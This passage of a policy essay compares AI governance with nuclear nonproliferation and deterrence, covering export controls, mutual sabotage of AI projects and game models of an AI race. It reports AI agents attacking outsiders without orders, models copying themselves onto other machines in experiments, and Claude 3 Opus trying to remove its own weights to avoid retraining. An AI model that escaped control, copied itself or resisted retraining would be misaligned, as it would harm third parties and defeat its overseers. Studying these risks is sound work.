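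A duty to tell other governments would have produced no reports during the July 2026 attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. But if the company had been required to report the alarms its staff investigated in the preceding weeks, an outsider could have asked why the tests were about to resume.

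## Limiting who has advanced AI, on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may own nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material in countries such as Japan and Brazil to check that their governments are keeping the promise they made under the treaty. Several scholars want a similar limit on who may have the most advanced AI. This idea depends heavily on the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used, because limiting the number of owners makes people safer only if the danger comes from what owners choose to do.

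### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give anyone else nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help other states make them. The other parties promise not to accept or build such weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

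In exchange, every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect help with equipment and knowledge. All members also agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

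The five have kept their weapons, which many other members resent. Still, the bomb has spread less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the great powers made nonproliferation central to their foreign policy, protecting states that went without the bomb and threatening states that sought it. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, that the superpowers agreed to the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries.

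The treaty's members state in its preamble their belief that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Each new owner is another government that could decide to use the bomb, and each has its own enemies, whom it could misjudge. The phrase about "control" follows the same reasoning. The United States kept bombs at allied airfields in Europe and held that this did not violate the treaty, because no ally could set one off without American permission. On that reading, the treaty limits who can decide to use nuclear weapons.

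### Waltz and Sagan on new owners

Kenneth Waltz, an influential American theorist of international relations, disputed the idea that the world is always safer when fewer states have nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) he argued that the slow spread of these weapons might make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that governments start wars when they expect to win without unbearable losses, and they can't expect that against an enemy with even a few nuclear bombs that might survive a first strike. Waltz thought new nuclear states would be as careful as the old ones, even if their leaders were neither wise nor kind, so long as those leaders wanted to stay alive and in power.

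Scott Sagan replied in a book the two men published in 1995. He argued that the armed forces holding the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and tend to hide mistakes, so they may do things that no sensible leader would want. They may press for an attack before a rival's arsenal is ready, store weapons where an enemy can easily destroy them, or neglect safety. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse than the United States had, because many have weak civilian control and little money for locks on their weapons. He cited a UN inspector's judgement that Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that the weapon might go off if it fell from a desk.

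Waltz and Sagan disagree about whether a nuclear state behaves like one cautious person or like a crowd of offices with their own habits, but both think the danger depends on how the owner behaves. Sagan is the better guide to AI because he expects harm that nobody in charge has chosen. But his remedies aim to make the owner more competent, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that competence is not enough. Anthropic's models behaved very differently in the same test, even though they all had the same owner.

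### Three schemes for AI

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a pact led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. The name comes from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate their own developers to a common safety standard, share AI's benefits, especially with poorer members, and keep dangerous models and the means to build them away from states outside the pact. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose its access to chips and models.

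O'Keefe sees a trap in the benefit-sharing. If a poorer member receives chips and model weights, it can leave the pact and keep them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version NPT+. A few major powers would keep the technology among themselves and agree on norms for its use. Other countries would receive economic help and could use AI through an interface without holding the model's weights. The researchers say this is the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology. They found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of such a technology when they had no substitute for it, and NPT+ would not require such restrictions. Verification would also be less intrusive, since officials would mostly track goods across borders.

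*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Regulators could therefore concentrate on five to ten very large firms. He adds that the case for this approach weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with far less computing power, or on chips spread over many sites.

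| Scheme | Who may hold the technology | What the others get | What holders must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Five states that tested a bomb before 1967 | Peaceful nuclear technology | Pass no weapons on and negotiate towards disarmament |
| Chips for Peace | Members, with most states free to join | Little, unless they join | Regulate their own developers and share the benefits |
| NPT+ | A few major powers | Economic help and use of AI at a distance | Follow agreed norms of use |
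| Secure Chips Agreement | Importers with certified regulation | Nothing until they qualify | Keep the certificate |

O'Keefe and Belfield improve on the NPT in one respect: both would make domestic regulation a condition of membership, whereas the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to guard their own weapons well. O'Keefe wants this condition partly because he thinks the most severe accidents may come from AI agents that people cannot control. He admits that his plan works best if private firms do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, and that governments may go easy on their national champions or build the systems themselves.

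### Export controls in practice

No country has signed anything like these pacts. Governments have so far used their own export controls instead. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted all countries into three groups and covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as the sale of chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

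A year later the same administration used export controls on two finished models. In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive meant to prevent foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

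China published draft controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. They cover placing restricted models on computers abroad, but still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". Technology that is already public is exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

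The American order restricted who could use the models, while the Chinese draft would restrict where they are kept. The Chinese approach is closer to the NPT's idea of control, because a company that keeps the weights can still cut off a customer. In both cases, officials worried about foreigners getting something valuable. But four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders during the test at Britain's AI Security Institute, which nobody would have called an unsuitable owner because it belongs to the government of a close American ally.

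### Cheap copies and matters of degree

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a nonproliferation regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can do without, as they do with plutonium and enriched uranium. According to the article, AI has no such ingredient. Companies want their models widely used, anyone can copy an openly released model, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, which may also learn to make its own.

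Their other main point is that AI is useful by degrees, as engines and electricity are, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. If a model that anyone can download is good enough for most commercial and military work, keeping the very best model from a rival achieves much less.

The point about copying is strong for models that a company has already released and weaker for models it keeps on its own machines, because only someone who already has the weights can copy a model for almost nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that running AI takes far more modest equipment than creating it, and that NPT+ fails if advanced systems cannot be contained. On degrees of value, the commentators grant that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept unproven. They conclude that export controls give governments time, and that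 governments should decide how to use it. That is a more modest purpose than the NPT's, but the delay could still help a government that needs a year to write safety rules.

### An owner who did nothing wrong

The NPT's limit on who owns nuclear weapons has been useful because a bomb in an arsenal does nothing until its owner decides to use it, apart from the accidents that locks and barriers are there to prevent. A reliable owner is therefore close to a guarantee of safety, and the rest of the world can worry about other governments instead.

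An AI agent can be unsafe even when its owner is trustworthy. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute would all have been in good standing under any of the three schemes when their agents attacked outsiders. Nobody had smuggled chips or stolen model weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues come close to this point when they write that many of AI's most severe dangers arise during development, and that a nonproliferation regime reduces them only by reducing the number of developers.

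They think whether limiting who has advanced AI is enough depends on whether the risks level off. The risks of nuclear weapons did. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, one more warhead added little, and the two could agree to cut their numbers. If developers learn to make AI reliably do what they intend, they may likewise have little reason to take chances for slightly more ability. If a riskier system always offers a large enough advantage, even a small group will keep taking chances until one ends in disaster.

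### Spread without a thief

Under the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to receive them. An AI model that copied itself to a new machine would spread without anyone giving or receiving it.

Researchers have now measured whether models can do this. In 2025 the British institute's Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the component skills and found no credible threat, though the models managed many of the parts and were improving fast. A year later Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each model to install a working copy of a model on another computer. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine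 months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Over a similar period OpenAI's models went from none of 47 to 12 of 36. These counts exclude runs in which a model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

The Claude and OpenAI models copied another developer's model because they have no access to their own weights. Some smaller models whose weights anyone can download copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In one trial, the first copy made a second on another machine and the second made a third, with no human help after the first instruction.

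The researchers gave the target machines deliberate weaknesses and none of the defences a real company would have. The machines also needed expensive processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are open to attack. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that large models are too bulky to move around a monitored network without attracting attention, and that copying a model as powerful as Mythos this way is not currently feasible.

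*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, estimates that models small enough to run on cheap household devices could have the skills to copy themselves by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their past rate. In Anthropic's simplified test, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four out of five trials, while smaller models failed to put the steps together (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Models copying themselves between household devices would spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, but there would be no central point where anyone could switch them off.

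Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers launched the models with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target machines had no passwords. He is right that the result falls short of the headline. The test does show that a freely available model can carry out the whole sequence against undefended machines, but not how long ordinary defences would hold.

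These experiments all measure ability, but inclination is harder to measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the British institute saw ability in its own tests rise from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, tried to remove its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. According to the podcaster Wiblin, METR has concluded that models inside leading companies could now start small rogue deployments of their own.

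People may start the copying themselves. A criminal who releases a self-copying model has decided to do harm, as has a terrorist with a stolen bomb. But after the first few copies, the criminal may have no more control over the model than anyone else does. If a family's television box is running part of a rogue model, the family is a possessor in the treaty's terms, even though they never chose to run it. Expelling their country from a pact would achieve nothing.

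### What a limit on owners can still do

Limits on chips still make it harder to train the largest models, but they do little about small models that already run on cheap equipment.

Nuclear security also carries over well to model weights, where it matters more. Guards at a plutonium store need to stop thieves and dishonest staff, but those protecting weights also need to stop the model itself, which works inside the company, perhaps alongside many other AIs. Belfield noted that, when he wrote, no AI company met even the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

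Some AI agents could spread without moving any model weights, so securing weights would not stop them. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of small text files, around 50 kilobytes, and direct whatever model they can reach. If such an agent depends on a company's model, the company can cut it off, which is easier to arrange when there are few companies.

Having few developers also leaves fewer suspects when a rule is broken or an attack occurs. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about states that break the rules, and it applies equally to agents that attack without anyone ordering them to. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents with the break-in. If only five organisations had been capable of running such agents, somebody could have contacted all of them in an afternoon.

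A supporter of nonproliferation can also reply that fewer developers would mean fewer accidents, whoever or whatever causes them. This is correct, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much it would help. Suppose n projects each have a chance p of losing control of a system in any year, and that their accidents are independent. Then the chance of at least one loss of control in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

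If p is 1 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Projects | At least one loss of control in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Cutting 50 projects to five therefore removes most of the yearly risk of an accident. The remaining risk exists even if all five governments are perfectly trustworthy, and over ten years it grows to what 50 projects would have produced in one year. Even a single project has nearly a one in ten chance of an accident in a decade.

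The value of p may change as n falls. If the five survivors race each other and p rises to 3 per cent, the yearly risk is 14 per cent, the same as for 15 projects at 1 per cent. The survivors may also take over the work of the projects that closed. If each agent carries some risk, running the same agents in fewer projects changes little by itself. But a regulator can watch five projects more closely than 15, which should lower p. That seems the best argument for a small club, and it works only if the members accept supervision, which the five nuclear powers have largely avoided.

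Nobody knows the value of p. An estimate would have to start from a count of past incidents, and California alleges that OpenAI has told the public about only some of its incidents.

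## Deterrence between states, from assured destruction to sabotage of AI projects

Limiting who owns a weapon does not settle how the owners treat one another. The nuclear powers have mostly relied on deterrence for that, and some writers expect the leading AI powers to do the same by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The best-known proposal threatens governments over what they build, before they use it, so it could also help prevent harm that nobody decided to cause.

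### How mutual assured destruction works

Suppose two hostile states keep all their nuclear bombers on a few airfields. Whichever attacks first can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) removes that reason, because each side has enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack, in submarines, in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, to destroy the attacker in return.

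Under assured destruction, missile defence is dangerous because a state with a good shield could hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles fired in return. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their 1990 joint statement on strategic stability aimed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" and favoured weapons that an attacker could not reliably destroy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the statement the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

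The threat of retaliation must also be believable. Once a country's cities have been destroyed, its leader gains nothing by killing millions of people on the other side, and an attacker might count on that. The Soviet Perimeter system was one answer. Threats are even harder to believe in smaller disputes, because few people would expect an American president to sacrifice New York over the access roads to West Berlin.

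In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling offered a solution he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Nobody believes a climber who threatens to jump off a cliff while roped to a rival. But Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope. A climber can move a little further down, where the footing is worse and either of them might slip. A government does much the same when it sends ships or troops into a confrontation. It raises the chance of a war that neither side wants until the other side would rather give way, and it doesn't have to threaten to start one.

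Such a war could start without an order from either leader. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. President Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Nuclear strategy therefore already allowed for harm that nobody chose. But leaders choose whether to step onto Schelling's slope, and they can climb back up, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

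For MAD to work, several things have to be true:

- The threat has to reach an identifiable person who makes the decision and wants to survive.
- Each side has to see roughly what forces the other has, recognise an attack and know who launched it.
- Harm has to follow a choice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list the inertness of nuclear weapons among the conditions that make MAD work.

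### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts this logic to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could escape from MAD by finding its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, or by building an effective missile shield. They expect that its rivals would foresee this and act to prevent it.

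Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, possibly in several steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they sign anything.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages, get into its staff's phones, watch its sites |
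| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, tamper with training data, make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

They think that nobody can defend a large AI project against all of this. A data centre above ground cannot withstand a hypersonic missile. Building it underground might take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

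Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival from finishing an AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (September 2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that a state can fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out, so MAIM doesn't depend on identifying attackers as MAD does. But MAIM requires more foresight, because while an early-warning officer needs to know whether missiles are in the air, a government following MAIM needs to know what a foreign research project will lead to.

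The proposal includes measures to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which steps they might take, and put data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. They would agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as they once agreed to limit missile defences. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, would let governments distinguish a project seeking dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will hold until states can verify each other's projects and develop more capable AI with less risk of attack.

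MAIM already allows for AI that acts without orders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI while hurrying to get ahead, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control of a very powerful AI. They count both dangers as reasons for sabotage. A state could therefore become a target because others thought it careless, even if nobody suspected it of hostile plans.

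So MAIM relies on only part of the use assumption. It assumes that some government decides to run the dangerous project, or could stop the company that runs it, since otherwise the threat would have nobody to influence, but it does not assume that great harm requires a decision to attack. This suits a large and deliberate attempt to build superintelligence. It does not suit the ordinary test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because no rival would have threatened sabotage over a test like that. It also would not help after an AI system had escaped and was running on machines elsewhere, because the threatened government could no longer do what its rivals demanded, and threatening the AI system itself is a different problem.

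AI agents acting on their own could also be mistaken for saboteurs. OpenAI's staff were slow to suspect their own agents in July 2026. If governments had been openly threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, a foreign intelligence service would have been the natural suspect. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it.

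Covert sabotage might even make loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that attackers could poison data or corrupt a model's weights, and that the sabotage would be hard to detect because training is already unpredictable. The aim is to weaken the model, but the developer's staff would be left with a model that had gone wrong in ways they could not explain, and they might still use it.

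### Whether the threats would work

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it detects the project early enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives several reasons why it might not. Outsiders can see data centres and count chips, but better algorithms are much less visible. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much it had done with modest resources. Progress might also come in sudden jumps, or from many laboratories at once. Spies who monitor a rival's work can also steal it, so the rival has good reason to hide what it is doing or pretend to be behind.

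A government might mistakenly attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first. Submarines and hardened silos relieve that pressure in the nuclear case.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but reply that this is a danger of building superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say the threat of sabotage at least gives states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, argues that this is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot see, so it cannot use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. It could threaten something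 unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Abecassis also doubts that MAIM has a usable red line, a threshold that everyone knows will bring a response if crossed. Hendrycks's main example is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Developers can also approach the line gradually, since each new model does a little more of the research. A model that is better at programming in general will also be better at improving AI, so there is no separate dangerous project to forbid.

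Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague lines. They note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems keen to find out how destructive it would have to be. They also cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. The cyberattack example is not very close, though, because a government that blacks out another country's power grid knows that it has done something extreme. A company that automates slightly more of its research each month might cross a vague line without the company or its government noticing.

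Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. According to Abecassis, developers watch training closely and can return to a copy saved before the interference. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, where players act out a crisis between governments, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI and both carry on more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

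Hendrycks and Khoja quote a deeper objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who analysed MAIM for the research organisation RAND. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, would reveal its intentions if it fortified its sites, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival down, but that is a weaker claim than that no state would dare to try.

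Sabotage might also lead to war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so, as Wildeford and Delaney note, a state thinking of sabotaging an American project might itself be deterred. Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attacks, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. If that is right, the last steps of MAIM are a bluff. But the article adds that leaders might still take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy took risks over Cuba.

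Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that large AI projects may gradually learn to protect themselves against hackers, perhaps by using AI to find and fix flaws, which would leave missiles as the only means of sabotage. They also observe that MAIM works only if the rivals already believe in it. The threat won't deter a government that has never heard of MAIM or thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, and such a government may not expect a rival to bomb its data centre.

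Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because seeking total dominance is the coercive act. They expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may come to agree, but until then a state whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably not accept that it was the aggressor.

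### The race as a game

MAIM's supporters and critics mostly assume that a state wants to race unless somebody stops it. A simple game with invented numbers helps show when that is true.

Two rivals each choose whether to race for superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. But any racing brings a chance p that somebody loses control of the AI, in which case each gets −20. A sole racer therefore expects 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The rival that held back expects −20p, and two racers expect 5 − 25p each.

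| What they do | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, one holds | 10 and 0 | 7 and −2 | 4 and −4 |
| Both race | 5 each | 2.5 each | 0 each |

At p = 0.1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 7 beats 6 and 2.5 beats −2. Both therefore race and get 2.5 each, though each would get 6 if both held, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.2, racing against a rival that holds brings only 4, so a state does best to hold if its rival holds and to race if its rival races, because 0 beats −4. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both states want restraint, but each will give it up if it expects the other to race. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma where 10 − 30p equals 6, at p = 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

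Between the second and third columns, the racer loses interest in racing alone even though nobody has threatened it, because it would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control. Under MAD, a state that attacks suffers only if its victim is able and willing to retaliate, whereas losing control of an AI would harm the racer without anyone deciding to harm it. AI's ability to act without orders weakens inspection and limits on ownership, but it also gives rivals a reason for restraint that nuclear weapons gave them only through retaliation.

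Racing in this way is like going down Schelling's slope, except that the racer may not be trying to frighten anyone and may be unable to climb back up.

#### Assurance

Since each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, we can ask how sure it needs to be. Suppose it thinks that its rival will hold with probability q. At p = 0.2, holding brings 6q − 4(1 − q) and racing brings 4q, so holding is better if q is more than two-thirds. The general condition is

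q > 5(1 − p) / (1 + 25p)

At p = 0.15 a state has to be about 89 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, but at p = 0.3 it has to be only about 41 per cent sure. States need to trust each other less when both believe a race is more dangerous. Inspections don't have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

But each leader acts on an estimate of p, and the estimates may differ. If one government believes p is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.2, the first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because holding would leave it with −4. Both would also race if each privately believed 0.2 but thought the other believed 0.1. To avoid a race, each government therefore has to be worried and to know that the other is worried, which is a reason to publish test results and to investigate accidents in a way that foreign experts find convincing.

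States also have to agree on how bad losing control would be. If it counted as −100 instead of −20, a state would stop wanting to race alone once the risk reached about 3.6 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that a chance above three in a million would be unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk rather than fall behind.

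#### What sabotage adds

The threat of sabotage does little to deter a state that wants to race. With p = 0.1 again, suppose that a rival that holds can stop a sole racer with probability s. If sabotage only returns the racer to its earlier payoff of 6, racing still brings between 6 and 7, however good the saboteurs are. This is the RAND researchers' objection in numbers. If the racer also loses an extra amount c when sabotage succeeds, racing is worse than holding once s is greater than 1/(1 + c). With an extra loss of 1, sabotage has to work more than half the time. If sabotage would often fail, the extra loss has to be large to deter a racer, which means threatening things other than the AI project.

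Sabotage is more useful as insurance. At p = 0.2 a state holds back only if it isn't too afraid of being left behind. If it had a chance s of stopping a cheating rival and returning both to 6, holding against a racer would bring 10s − 4, which is better than joining the race once s is above 40 per cent. The ability to interfere could therefore give a nervous government the confidence to hold. All of this depends on the sabotage not starting a war, which the calculation leaves out and which might be worse than any outcome in the table.

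#### A fuller version

In the game, two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer instead had its own independent chance p of losing control, a state would do best to hold when p was above 0.2, even if its rival raced.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more realistic model, in which one state may be ahead, the value of winning can vary, and nobody knows for certain that superintelligence is possible. They assume that racing brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state would choose to pause. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and success is fairly predictable, a joint pause would be stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state should pause while its rival races only once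 the ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those ratios, the states face the same trust dilemma as above. With more uncertainty about the technology, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

If the states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement between them would therefore have to reassure the weaker state as well as restrain the stronger one.

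Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise how bad a loss of control would be. They point to open letters by scientists, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. This evidence is stronger for the views of scientists and voters than for those of the leaders who would have to pause. In September 2026 President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

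### Why a state might hold back in its own interest

Other writers reach the trust dilemma without calculating p. Katzke and Futerman start by accepting the claim by advocates of racing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Such a weapon would have to improve so fast that rivals had no time to catch up. That speed would also leave its makers little time to learn to control it, and losing control would be worst with a system that could overwhelm every army in the world. In terms of the game, nobody can raise the prize of 10 without also raising p and the size of the loss.

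They note that much of superintelligence's military value comes from its ability to act without a human in the loop. They also doubt that winning would be as good as it looks, even if the winner keeps control, because the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each, two that race get 1 each, and a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because the illustration assumes that racing alone is hardly better than racing together, which an advocate of racing would deny. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a cautious state races anyway. The United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance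 of ending in disaster, but that stopping would leave a 20 per cent chance of China building superintelligence with an equally bad result. It therefore goes ahead, and its choice depends mostly on a guess about China.

They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary commercial AI. This looks less convincing than it did in 2024. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier companies plan to have AI do their AI research. The same companies sell AI to the public, so an inspector would have to tell the two activities apart inside one firm.

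Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same result in stages. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not bring domination if rivals could steal the technology or attack. Finally, they raise the payoff for both holding back from 3 to 5 because rivals that cooperate could make AI safer.

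They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Their order still makes racing the best choice after the first change, whatever the rival does, and this stops only when they cut the rewards of winning alone. Their argument is stronger than their tables suggest, because a state that raced alone could lose control too, and that risk should have reduced its payoff from the start.

They are also unsure whether a state should race if it were certain its rival would. They think nobody can be certain of this, and that a state that races because it assumes others will could cause them to race. In July 2025 they argued that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models were openly available.

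Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, and they still thought that China was not obviously racing, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy was inconsistent too, since Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. If this is right, leaders have more to fear from a false belief about their rival than from the rival's actual plans. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

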